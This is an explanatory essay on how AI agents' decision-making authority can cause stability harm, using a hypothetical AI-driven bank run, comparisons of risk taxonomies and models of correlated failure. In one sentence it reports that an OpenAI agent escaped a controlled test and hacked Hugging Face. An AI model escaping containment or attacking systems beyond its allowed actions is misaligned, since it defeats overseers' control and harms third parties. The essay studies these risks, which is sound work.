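# How AI decision-making authority can harm the stability of society, and how such harm differs from misuse

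## Decision-making authority and three kinds of harm

Stability-of-society harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is damage to the working of institutions that many people depend on, such as payment systems, markets, welfare benefits or courts, when the damage arises from decisions that AI systems make or carry out. It can happen although nobody intends it and although each decision looks reasonable taken alone. Stability harm, for short, differs from two more familiar kinds. Direct harm is harm that a system's own output or action does to an identifiable person, for instance a patient who follows wrong medical advice. Misuse harm follows because a person deliberately uses an AI system for a harmful end, such as fraud. (A crash in the shares of AI companies can also shake banks and pension funds, but its cause lies in how people invested, which is a separate subject.)

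Much of the concern is about AI agents, systems that carry out a chain of actions towards a goal rather than only giving answers. A program that compares interest rates every night and moves a customer's money to the best account is an agent, while a chatbot that explains savings accounts is not. The difference is decision-making authority, the power of a system's output to take effect. Authority is distinct from ability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose how far an agent runs without its user separately from how capable it is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. A bank could, for example, use the strongest model on the market only to draft letters.

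### Four levels of authority

Suppose a bank offers its customers an AI system to look after their savings. The same model could have any of four levels of decision-making authority.

1. The system advises. It tells a customer that a one-year deposit would pay her more, and she moves the money herself or leaves it where it is.
2. The system acts after approval. It fills in the transfer and waits for her to press "confirm".
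3. The system acts subject to later review. It moves the money at once, and she or someone at the bank looks at the transfer afterwards and can try to correct it.
4. The system acts without review. It moves money whenever its instructions call for it, and nobody routinely looks.

The levels differ in the place of human review, in which a person checks a decision before or after it takes effect. Such scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has four levels similar to the bank's: systems that only assist, systems that need a person's confirmation, systems whose decisions a person can correct afterwards, and systems that normally need no intervention.

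The same term can mean different things on different scales, though. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares two current scales that both use "consultant." On one, the consultant is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it. On the other, by Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the *user*, whom a largely self-directed agent occasionally asks for an opinion. "Approver" is also easy to misread. It is the fourth of Feng and colleagues' five levels because their approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or the action is risky, whereas the bank's customer at level two approves every transfer.

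A level of authority applies to an action more than to a system. The savings agent might move $50 on its own but need approval to move $5,000. In draft guidance of June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that sets standards for financial regulation, suggested such controls for agents that handle customers' funds, including human approval or a second authorisation above a certain value. Under the final guidance, published in October, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped the draft's recommendation to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A manager can rely on an employee's common sense to fill the gaps in a loose brief,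 but a bank has to spell out an agent's limits.

A system's level on paper can also overstate how much control people have over it. Under the FSB draft, oversight is meaningful only if the overseers have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and the draft advises firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything unchanged. If a customer presses "confirm" without reading, the system is in practice operating at level four, even though it requires confirmation.

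### Permissions, reach, speed and reversibility

Two systems at the same level can differ enormously in what they can damage, partly because they have different permissions, the set of things a system may do. Feng and colleagues call this agency and distinguish it from autonomy. In their example, an agent that runs all day in the background with nobody watching, but can only use a calculator, has high autonomy and low agency. A savings agent that can move money only between a customer's own accounts also has fairly low agency. If it could pay anyone in the world, it could do much more damage, even with exactly the same review.

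The harm also depends on how many people a system reaches. A bad rule in one customer's agent costs that customer money, but if the rule is in the model behind every agent, it costs all the customers money on the same day. This is common failure, in which one fault makes many systems fail together because they share a model, data or a supplier. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) gives the example of driverless cars whose vision systems fail in the same extreme weather, so that many crash at once and the damage spreads to road networks and supply chains. How quickly the danger grows as more systems share these components is a question for mathematical models.

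Whether a decision is too fast depends on how quickly people can respond to it. A bank has time to ring the customer about a transfer that takes two days, but if thousands of transfers finish in a few minutes, the staff who could have stopped them may still be reading the first alert. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* makes the general point that it isn't obvious how people could oversee decisions that come too fast to follow or are too hard to understand.

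Later review is more useful when the action can be reversed. If the bank can cancel a mistaken transfer, level three offers real protection. If the money has gone to a thief abroad, the reviewer can do little about it, so for that action level three is hardly better than level four. Actions that people can reverse individually may also have a combined effect that they cannot reverse. For example, any customer who withdraws her savings can return them the next day, but if the bank has sold bonds at a loss to pay everyone out, it cannot undo those sales.

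### Three cases at one bank

In the first case, the bank's AI system advises a retired customer to lock her savings away for five years, although she has said she needs the money for a new roof in the spring. She follows the advice and later pays a penalty to withdraw the money early. In the second case, a fraudster uses an AI system to write convincing messages in the bank's name, collects passcodes from forty customers and empties their accounts.

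The figures in the third case are invented. The bank holds $2 billion in deposits. Like any bank, it has lent out or invested most of that for years ahead, and it can pay out $200 million at short notice. One morning it discloses a worrying loss on its bonds, which it can survive if depositors stay. About 25,000 customers have agents with permission to move their savings, which average $10,000 each. The agents correctly read the loss as a warning sign. Within eight minutes they request $250 million, and the bank stops paying.

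| | Bad advice | Emptied accounts | Mass withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who intended harm? | Nobody | The fraudster | Nobody |
| Was any single act wrong? | Yes, the advice | Yes, the theft | None of the withdrawals |
| Who is the victim? | One customer | Forty account holders | Everyone who relies on the bank, with or without an agent |
| Would removing one actor have prevented it? | Yes, the bank's system | Yes, the fraudster | No, unless the agents share a supplier |

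The mass withdrawal is hypothetical. Technical hurdles and depositors' inertia stand in the way for now, according to Crosman (*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, 2026). But US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr has warned that agents may move deposits faster than banks can respond (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026).

Intent in the first row means a person's intent. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, an incident that The Express Tribune lists among those that have worried policymakers. It would have been misuse if a person had directed the agent to hack the company. According to the newspaper's account nobody did, so it was direct harm to a company, although it resembled a crime. People can still be to blame for harm they did not intend. The bank in the first case, for example,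 may well have been negligent.

In the mass withdrawal in the second row, each agent read the news correctly and served its customer. Once the others had begun to leave, leaving was the right move for each customer who stood to lose money. (Deposit insurance weakens this motive for customers it covers in full.) This is herding, in which many decision-makers take the same action at about the same time, and it doesn't require any of them to make a mistake. People are most likely to dispute this row, since it seems that someone must have done something wrong. Perhaps the bank kept too little cash, its supervisor let it, or the agents' designers should have foreseen the run, but none of these is a fault in the withdrawals that emptied the bank.

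Testing can therefore miss this kind of harm. An engineer who examined any one of the 25,000 agents would find it working as designed. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* states that testing a system can reveal unintended behaviour but cannot show where a system that behaves as intended will still cause wider structural harm. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England drew a similar conclusion about finance in a June 2026 speech, available on the website of the BIS, an organisation of central banks. She widened the question from whether firms can use models well to whether the financial system can observe and contain what the models then do.

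Many of the victims never used an AI system. A bakery that keeps its payroll account at the bank cannot pay its staff on Friday. Depositors at a second bank that holds similar bonds panic, and its agents start to move too. Contagion is this spread of failure from one institution to others that depend on it or react to it. In finance, systemic risk is the risk that such trouble spreads until the whole system stops working. AI law and AI research also use the term, but more loosely.

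Without one of the agents in the third case, the bank would still face demands for $249,990,000 and fail. At least 5,000 agents would have had to hold back for the cash to last. But if all 25,000 run on one supplier's model with the same built-in threshold for alarm, a different decision by that supplier might have spread the withdrawals over a week. The entry in the last row therefore depends on who counts as an actor.

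It also depends on whether one considers each agent's authority or their combined authority. Each agent in the third case has very little, since it can act on only one account, reaches one customer, and makes a transfer she can reverse. A regulator who assessed the agents one by one would probably pass them all, because only their combined authority was enough to bring down the bank. Moving the agents from level four to level two, where customers must approve the transfers, might not prevent the collapse. Approval works by catching errors, and these withdrawals are not errors. A customer who reads "your bank has reported a loss, move your savings?" has every reason to say yes. Approval would still delay some withdrawals, since some customers would be asleep, at work or slow to respond. That delay might be enough to save the bank, but it would come from customers' inertia rather than their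 judgement.

### Stability and justice

In discussing stability harm, we call an institution stable if it keeps doing what people rely on it to do and recovers when something goes wrong. An institution can therefore change a great deal without stability harm. A bank may close half its branches, replace its clerks with software, or merge with a rival and cease to exist as a company. If its customers can still pay their rent on time, there is no stability harm, though the clerks may have other grievances. Even a bank's failure need not cause stability harm if another institution takes over its function. For example, a supervisor may close a badly run bank on Friday, and its customers may find their accounts open at another bank on Monday.

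One weakness of the definition is that people disagree about what an institution is for. Suppose a benefits office pays on time but no longer has anyone who can explain a refusal. Someone who thinks its function is to send out money will see no damage, while someone who thinks it also owes claimants a reason will see considerable damage.

Stability also differs from justice. Imagine that the bank's lending system rejects every applicant from one poor district, whatever their income, and runs this way for thirty years without disruption. Deposits are safe and payments clear. Thousands of applicants suffer direct harm, but there is no stability harm, because the bank works as its depositors expect. Automation could even make the arrangement more stable, since a human clerk might occasionally have bent the rule. Now imagine that the district's residents and their sympathisers withdraw their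 savings in protest, and the bank gives in after a week. The protest may well have been right even though it endangered the bank's stability, so treating stability as a measure of good outcomes would mean siding with the bank in both cases.

Outward calm is poor evidence of stability. In a scenario from *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, a police force uses AI to make a community safer, but the system instead raises people's *reported* sense of safety by driving down complaints and hiding failures. The figures look stable, but the police have lost the information they would need to fix problems. To decide which changes to accept when people cannot agree on outcomes, the chapter points to thinkers who would look at whether the decision is open to public scrutiny, revision and appeal. That is a sensible test of whether a change is legitimate, but a legitimate change can still destabilize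 society, for example by bringing down the payment system.

### Where the kinds overlap

A single event can cause two or all three kinds of harm, because each is defined by different facts. Direct harm depends on who is hurt and by what route, misuse harm on what a person meant to do, and stability harm on what stops working. Published classifications of AI risk draw the lines in different places. The emptied accounts are both a misuse harm and a direct harm if the fraudster's AI system sends the transfers itself, since its own action then harms forty identifiable people. Bad advice can also grow into a stability harm. If forty thousand customers take out the same unsuitable mortgage, each suffers a direct harm, and their number alone does not make it a stability harm. If they all default in the same quarter and the bank can no longer lend or pay, there is a stability harm too.

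Suppose the warning sign in the third case is forged. A fraudster who has bet on a fall in the bank's shares publishes a fake report of losses, and the customers' agents reasonably act on it. The run is then both misuse harm and stability harm, and customers who lose money may also have suffered direct harm. The police can arrest the fraudster, but a genuine report of losses could still cause another run, because the same 25,000 agents and $200 million in ready cash would remain.

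## How classifications of AI risk separate stability harms from misuse

Published classifications of AI risk would categorize a bank run differently, mainly because some sort harms by cause, including who acted and what they intended, while others sort by who or what suffers, regardless of intent. A run that starts with a forged report is misuse under the first approach and harm to society under the second, and the two labels are compatible.

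*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects schemes for classifying AI risk in a database that held 74 schemes and 1,725 risks by March 2026. Of the risks that could be coded by cause, 35% were intentional, 35% were unintentional, and the rest had no clearly stated intent. Only 7% of the schemes covered risks from interactions between several AI systems, like those among the 25,000 savings agents that caused their bank to fail.

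### What counts as misuse

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". Because the user must intend the harm, the definition excludes accidents and incompetent use, as they point out. Under this definition, a benefits officer who misreads an AI system's score and stops a family's payments has not misused the system, however bad the result. Neither has a bank customer whose AI agent joins a run on the bank to protect her savings.

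The definition also depends on what counts as harmful, which Anderljung and Hazell admit is a political question. They list the use of visual recognition to identify and persecute minorities as misuse, but a government that does this would probably call it policing. So they stick to cases that large parts of society would see as harmful.

Misuse in this sense follows a sequence called the Misuse Chain. Someone acquires the means, including things other than AI, such as the ingredients for a toxin. The misuse then causes harm, and afterwards society responds. A developer can intervene at the start by refusing service to known scammers, and a court can intervene at the end by punishing the culprit. Neither would help much against the mass withdrawal, because all 25,000 customers would pass the check and none has committed an offence. Measures in the middle of the chain, which limit the damage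 once it has begun, would help more. For example, a pause on large withdrawals slows a run whether or not anyone meant to start it.

### Schemes that sort by cause

For several years, people usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They added a third perspective, structure, meaning the environment and incentives under which people make decisions. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War, which ran as designed and which nobody misused. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent but disputed interpretation this helped turn a crisis into a general war.

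They classify a risk by asking how much the chance of harm would fall if one actor were different. A risk is misuse if the chance would fall considerably had one malicious person had different motives or no access. It is an accident if the chance would fall considerably had one engineer been more careful or competent. It is structural if changing the behaviour of any one actor, human or otherwise, would leave the risk about as high as before. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

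By this rule, the mass withdrawal is structural if the customers' agents are independent, but looks more like an accident if they share a supplier who could have been more careful. In both cases, the same bank fails and the same bakery cannot pay its staff. So structural risk is not quite the same as stability harm, which is defined by what stops working rather than by how the harm arises. A structural effect also need not harm stability. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count the erosion of privacy as a possible structural effect of AI, and privacy can erode while every bank and court keeps working.

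*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies harms to society as a whole by accountability, based on whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. If no single institution is primarily responsible, the type is "diffusion of responsibility". The paper's real example is the 2010 flash crash, in which trading programs from many companies interacted. If one institution is responsible, the effects of its technology may be bigger than it expected, worse than it expected, or a side effect to which it was wilfully indifferent. The remaining two types are deliberate weaponisation by criminals and by states. *TASRA* thus treats misuse as one cause of society-wide harm, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe had treated it as a separate category alongside structural risk.

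One of Critch and Russell's invented stories shows how herding can fall into an unexpected category. A chatbot that gives advice on personal stress does well in a six-month trial. Once it becomes popular, it advises whole groups of friends to distance themselves from their sources of stress, and because the friends are all considering this at once, many leave their jobs or colleges together. Unemployment rises and public education suffers. Because one team built the chatbot, Critch and Russell classify this as an effect that is bigger than expected. If a dozen companies had built similar chatbots, the same harm would presumably count as diffusion of responsibility.

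The scheme of Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, grew out of real cases. She worked from more than 200 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, and then checked the result against a random sample of 200. Three of her mechanisms are intentional:

- harm by design, in which the developer builds a system to do harm;
- misuse, in which a user turns a system to harm against its developer's intentions;
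- attacks on AI systems, in which an outsider's cyberattack causes the harm.

The other three are unintentional:

- AI failures, such as errors and bias;
- failures of human oversight, in which the people who should catch an error don't;
- integration harm, in which a system works as intended but damages the setting in which somebody has placed it.

Hoffmann defines misuse more narrowly than Anderljung and Hazell do. When a developer builds an app to produce fake nude pictures of real people, she classifies the resulting harm as "by design", while Anderljung and Hazell's definition of misuse also covers the people who use the app.

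Integration harm is the category closest to stability harm. After the Chicago police introduced ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, its alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day, and they responded more slowly to emergency calls. Nobody had misused or attacked the system. But the category also includes a Starbucks scheduling program that gave employees unpredictable hours, which hurt the employees without stopping any institution from working. Hoffmann leaves out harms that don't occur as separate incidents, such as the effect of overreliance on AI in education, so her counts would not include a court system that gets slightly worse every year.

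### Schemes that sort by what suffers

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes AI harms by whose interests they set back. Individual harm affects one person. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group, such as the people a biased face-recognition system misidentifies because of their skin colour. Societal harm affects an interest that everyone shares, such as living in a society that treats its citizens equally, so it extends to people the system never touches. Under this classification, the forty thousand customers with unsuitable mortgages suffer collective harm.

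Her example from public administration most directly concerns decision-making authority. An official relies on an AI system to decide cases about welfare benefits or tax fraud. The official remains accountable for each decision but may not know enough to judge the system's output, and a long backlog discourages careful checks because they add delay. An applicant who gets a wrong decision suffers individual harm. If nobody can properly answer for the legality of such decisions, the rule of law also suffers, which affects people who have never applied for anything.

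Smuha's scheme does not classify harms by intent. She counts both the deliberate manipulation of voters and the well-meant use of AI in a benefits office as societal harms. But she defines harm as a *wrongful* setback to an interest, and it's hard to identify a wrong in the mass withdrawal. A strict reader could exclude such cases, though she probably doesn't mean to, since she allows that there may be no single problematic cause in a network of organisations.

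The distinction has a legal purpose. To challenge a practice under EU law, people generally have to show that it breached their own rights or damaged their own interests. Smuha gives three reasons why this requirement protects society poorly: people may not know that a system affected them, their loss may be too small to be worth a lawsuit, and they may have agreed to the practice in return for a personal benefit. She looks to environmental law, which lets members of the public challenge certain decisions without showing that they were personally harmed.

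*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) also classifies risks by the damage they cause, but groups that damage by area of life. It derives 13 categories from 86 academic papers: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare. It separately lists 50 sources of these risks, including terrorists' access to AI, high levels of decision-making autonomy, and "algorithmic monoculture", the dominance of a few models whose failure would affect everyone. The taxonomy therefore treats misuse and delegated authority as different causes of the same kinds of damage. The review records what academics have written without judging how plausible it is.

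*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for writers of standards, also lists both sources and impacts of risk. It covers general-purpose models from design and training to deployment, and includes measures to manage the risks. The impacts it lists are social, environmental, physical, military and economic. It warns that a developer may wrongly conclude that it has dealt with a systemic risk, because a model that shows no dangerous behaviour in tests can still be unsafe.

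### EU rules and developers' own documents

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, if the models carry "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a large-scale risk that is specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities" and significantly affects the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable damage to things such as public health, security or society as a whole. Uuk and colleagues point out that this differs from systemic risk in the financial sense.

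The preamble's examples mix different kinds of harm, listing deliberate misuse and weapons development alongside disruptions of critical sectors and an event that sets off a chain reaction across a city or a whole field of activity. The preamble also lists a model's autonomy and access to tools among the factors that affect the risk, so authority does count as a risk factor under the Act. The link to high-impact capabilities fits stability harm less well. The savings agents needed a shared trigger for alarm and permission to move money, and a fairly simple program could have had both. Hoffmann found that in practice the risk of harm is only weakly connected to a model's capability, and many of her cases involve single-purpose systems.

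Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The code lists four risks that these developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, but the fixed list does not include a bank run or a collapse in benefit payments. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium, argues more broadly that EU rules concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and harm to individuals, and so miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

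Documents from two AI developers include the category but do little with it. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on the safety of advanced AI lists structural risks as one of four areas and describes them much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe do, as harms that changing one person or one system would not have prevented. It then concentrates on misuse and on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, the models should not undermine the structures that support public debate and self-government. Its main examples are concentrations of power and people's loss of independent judgement. It also mentions financial systems, but as something an attacker might want help damaging. This is sensible advice for one model in one conversation, but it does not help with the run, because each agent involved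 could follow it perfectly.

### One event under every scheme

One of Hoffmann's cases shows how much the answers can differ. Immigrants to the United Kingdom had to prove that they could speak English, and many took a test run by ETS. To catch stand-ins, ETS used voice-recognition software that looked for the same voice on several recordings. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, and they did for more than half of the flagged tests. The government then cancelled thousands of visas and began deporting people.

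In the table below, only the entry for human oversight comes directly from a source. The others come from applying each scheme's rule to the facts that Hoffmann gives.

| Scheme | What decides the category | The visa cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and Hazell | Whether someone used AI in order to do harm | Not misuse |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Whether changing one actor would lower the risk | Accident |
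| Critch and Russell | Who was responsible and whether they acted deliberately | Worse than expected, or wilful indifference |
| Hoffmann | How the harm came about | Failure of human oversight |
| Smuha | Whose interest suffers | Individual, collective and societal harm |
| Uuk and colleagues | Which area of life suffers | Fundamental rights |
| EU AI Act | Whether the risk comes from a powerful general-purpose model | Not a systemic risk |

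None of the schemes classifies this case as misuse, but they differ on whether it was a harm to society. The 97% figure matters a lot in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scheme because one alert manager who saw it could have stopped the whole process, so a change in one person's behaviour would have made a large difference. Critch and Russell's classification depends on what people knew. If nobody noticed the figure, a well-meant check went wrong, but if managers noticed it and carried on, they were wilfully indifferent. Someone who thinks that ETS, its reviewers and the government share the responsibility too evenly to single one out would instead classify the case as diffusion of responsibility.

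Under Smuha's rule, the harm is societal because everyone in the country, accused or not, has an interest in the government deporting people only on sound evidence. The case fits Uuk and colleagues' category of fundamental rights, but their review concentrates on general-purpose AI, and this voice recognition does only one task. The EU definition excludes it for the same reason. On stability, the visa system kept processing people throughout, but whether it was still working depends on whether its function is to issue decisions or to issue decisions with some basis in fact. The same disagreement arises over the benefits office that pays on time but can't explain a refusal.

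### Objections to the distinction

Critics can call stability harm a leftover category for whatever is neither accident nor misuse, and the literature partly supports them. Critch and Russell describe diffusion of responsibility as a hedge in case their other five types leave something out. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. When Slattery and colleagues coded their 1,725 risks, they found some descriptions too broad to use. Their example, "damage to political and economic institutions", is close to a definition of stability harm.

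However, stability harms have at least two tests of their own, which a residual category would not have. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's rule can exclude cases. Stopping any single independent agent would not have saved the bank in the mass withdrawal, but stopping one person might have been enough in the visa case. Smuha's rule requires an interest that people outside the system share, and forty thousand bad mortgages can fail to meet that requirement. The objection does succeed against claims of "damage to institutions" that don't specify the institution, the function that stopped and how AI decisions stopped it.

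Critch and Russell suggest that a scheme for classifying risks is useful only if it reveals new risks or points to remedies. Sorting risks by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month, for example, would cover every case but do neither. A structural category meets this standard if it helps a regulator see that removing one bad or careless actor will not end the danger.

The view that every structural harm comes down to somebody's negligent choice is harder to answer, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own example seems to support it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian it had detected early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off its emergency brake, fearing that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that more or better engineers might have helped, but they stress that the engineers were trying to impress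 a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Their replacements would have faced the same pressure.

The same difficulty arises in the online debate under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, which concerns existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). One commenter places negligent but unintended harms between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, observes that people still assign blame for accidents, as they do to Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, while "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. If "structural" does mean that, a case with even one negligent party is not structural.

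That concedes too much to the objection. Whether someone deserves blame is a separate question from whether acting differently would have prevented the harm. Smuha describes how the makers of a system's components, the staff of the organisation that uses it, and other organisations connected to it can all contribute to a harm at once. Each may have been slightly careless, yet correcting any one lapse might not have prevented the harm. The objection is right about the visa case but wrong about the run by independent agents, so it has to be settled case by case.

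Hoffmann treats intention as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle. She notes that outsiders rarely learn how developers made their decisions, and she assumes that harm was unintended unless there is evidence to the contrary. Her totals for unintentional harm may therefore include some harm caused by recklessness.

The third objection is that intent is irrelevant to the victims, and as far as the damage goes, this is correct. A baker who can't pay her staff is in the same position whether a fraudster or a true report started the bank run, and a fund that compensates victims might reasonably treat the two cases alike. Smuha's and Uuk's schemes don't distinguish them either.

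Intent matters for responsibility and prevention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that courts distinguish premeditated acts from unintended mistakes and attach different consequences to them. Hoffmann argues that defenders can design measures against a motivated attacker or malicious user, while unintended harm usually needs several measures from several parties. Security checks may stop misuse but do nothing about integration harm. Attackers also adapt. If a bank blocks one kind of forged message, the fraudster tries another, whereas an honest customer's agent has no incentive to get round a withdrawal limit unless its designers have given it one.

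### When an attacker exploits authority that others delegated

The distinction is hardest to draw when a malicious person exploits authority that someone else handed over in good faith. Hoffmann describes a case on TikTok, which sometimes removed posts automatically once enough users had reported them, whether or not the posts broke any rule. Right-wing trolls noticed this and mass-reported posts by members of minority groups, which the system then took down as designed. Users could appeal, but the penalties grew with repeated reports and could end in the deletion of an account.

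Hoffmann classes this as misuse, and the trolls did intend harm. But they did not operate the moderation system or break into it. They gave false information to someone else's system and let it act. The definition of misuse as intentional *use* of AI must be read a little loosely to cover this, and more loosely still to cover the fraudster with the forged report of a bank's losses. He may have typed the report himself and never touched an AI system, and the customers who did use the AI meant no harm.

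Without the attackers, this particular attack on TikTok would not have happened, but the system could still have removed a lawful video that many people sincerely disliked, because it counted reports whether or not they were honest. If the attackers had acted but the system could only send heavily reported posts to human reviewers, they could still have wasted the reviewers' time, but they could not have removed a post merely by reporting it. The harm happened on that day and to those people because of the attackers, but false reports were enough to cause it because the system had been given the authority to remove posts.

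An investigator can therefore record the malicious trigger and the authority it exploited as two causes of one event. A platform that treats the event only as misuse will ban some accounts but keep the automatic removal rule, while one that treats it only as structural will leave the trolls free to look for another rule to exploit. Delegating the authority in good faith doesn't settle how to classify the harm either. Even if TikTok did not intend censorship, leaving the rule unchanged after the first campaign succeeded would have been a choice made with knowledge of the consequences, closer to what Critch and Russell call wilful indifference.

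The same event can also be classified differently depending on whether we consider one person or society. For the person whose account disappears, the TikTok case is direct harm. It becomes stability harm only if so many people lose access that the platform no longer works as a place where they can speak, and people will disagree about whether a commercial video service is an institution of that kind. Payment and benefit systems leave less room for doubt. An attacker also has more to gain from a single false signal in these systems, because one shared system may act on it for everybody, and mathematical models can show how much more.

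## Mathematical models of harm when AI systems hold authority

The simplest mathematical model of harm from an AI system multiplies three quantities:

Expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity of the harm × number of people affected

"Expected" means the average over many days or cases. A developer who improves a model mostly lowers the probability. The organisation that deploys the model strongly influences the other two quantities, because it decides what the system may do, for how many people, and whether anyone can undo the result. It also influences the probability, because a reviewer can stop a harmful action before it does damage. The organisation's decisions can therefore increase harm even if the model does not change.

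Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system that makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 100 wrong decisions. If reviewers check every decision before it takes effect and catch 90% of the errors, 10 wrong decisions reach claimants. If the office abolishes review, all 100 do. The harm has grown tenfold, although an engineer who measured the system's accuracy would find 99% both times. (The 90% is an assumption, and how often real reviewers catch errors is a matter for experiments.)

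The office can get the same result without abolishing anything. Suppose its workload triples to 30,000 decisions a day, but its reviewers still have time for only 10,000. The reviewers miss 10 errors, and another 200 are among the decisions that nobody checks, so the number of errors that take effect rises from 10 to 210.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee of the US Federal Reserve adapt a formula that banks use to calculate the expected loss on a loan. The formula multiplies the probability that the borrower defaults by the share of the money the bank cannot recover and by the amount outstanding. For an AI agent, they replace these with the probability of a harmful action, the severity that remains after any repair, and the "blast radius", meaning the records, accounts or dollars that the action can reach. They chose all their parameter values to illustrate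 the model's structure and did not estimate them from any real system or market.

In their version, the probability depends on how long an agent runs between checks. If each step has a chance *h* of causing harm and the agent takes *T* steps before anyone looks, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. With a chance of 0.1% per step, that comes to about 1% over 10 steps and 9.5% over 100. (Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the number of steps more than doubles the probability, but by their own formula it slightly less than doubles it.)

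Severity also depends on how likely someone is to detect the harm in time and, if they do, how likely they are to put it right. Suppose an agent wrongly pays out $1,000, the bank notices in time in 80% of cases, and it recovers the money in half of those. The average loss is $600. If the bank checks payments weekly instead of daily and notices in time in only 20% of cases, the average loss rises to $900.

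Multiplying the factors' averages can badly understate the harm, because the factors tend to get worse together. An attacker who tricks an agent into a harmful action may also hide the evidence and gain access to more accounts. In a simulation of customer-service sessions by Nagaraj and Lee, multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure was $1,775. Attacks affected 3% of all sessions but accounted for 98% of the costliest 1% of sessions.

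### Common failure

Even a correct estimate of expected harm is a poor guide to stability, because institutions built to survive an average day tend to fail on an extreme one. Suppose 1,000 AI agents each control $10 million, and each has a 1% chance per day of wrongly withdrawing all of it. If the agents fail independently, an average of ten fail and $100 million goes missing each day. The average is the same if they all run on one faulty model and always fail together, but then the full $10 billion goes missing on about one day in 100.

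If failures are independent, the daily loss is usually between $40 million and $160 million. If they are fully shared, nothing is lost on 99 days out of 100, and all $10 billion is lost on the remaining day. The standard deviation, which measures how far outcomes typically lie from the average, is about $31 million for independent failures and $995 million for fully shared ones.

Both figures come from a formula for the variance, the square of the standard deviation, of the number of agents that fail in a day:

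Variance = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *N* is the number of agents (1,000), *p* is the chance that any one of them fails on a given day (0.01), and *ρ* is the correlation between the failures of any two agents, which is 0 if one agent's failure makes another's no more likely and 1 if they always fail together. With *ρ* at 0, the square bracket equals 1 and the variance is 9.9. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 3.1 agents, or $31 million at $10 million each. With *ρ* at 1, the bracket equals 1,000, the variance is 9,900, and the standard deviation is 99.5 agents, or $995 million.

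A correlation far too small to notice in any two agents can matter, because a thousand agents form 499,500 pairs and each pair adds a little to the variance. If *ρ* is only 0.01, the standard deviation is $104 million, more than three times the figure for independent agents.

Whether such losses harm stability depends on how much the payment system can absorb. If it can absorb $500 million in a day, independent failures would practically never exceed that limit, because more than 50 agents would have to fail in one day, and the average is ten. Fully shared failures would exceed it two or three times in a working year. If the system can absorb only $50 million, independent failures would exceed that limit on about 93% of days, and shared failures on 1%. Shared failure is therefore the greater danger for institutions that can already absorb their ordinary losses, which includes most working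 banks.

One well-tested shared model may fail less often than a thousand home-made ones, and the gain could be large. If sharing cuts the chance of failure to 0.1% a day, the expected daily loss falls from $100 million to $10 million. But the shared model would still fail about once in four working years, and each failure would still lose $10 billion. Better testing would make such failures rarer but no smaller, whereas limiting each agent's withdrawals to $1 million would reduce the loss to $1 billion. Experiments are needed to measure how alike agents' failures really are.

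### A floor that more agents cannot lower

Banks and insurers normally make their losses more predictable by holding many loans or policies. One house fire could ruin a homeowner, but an insurer with 100,000 policies can predict its fire claims fairly well. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of AI agents, a single agent needs a reserve of $2,245 to cover its recoverable losses in 99% of cases. The reserve falls to $153 per agent with 256 independent agents, but only to $782 per agent if all 256 use the same underlying model.

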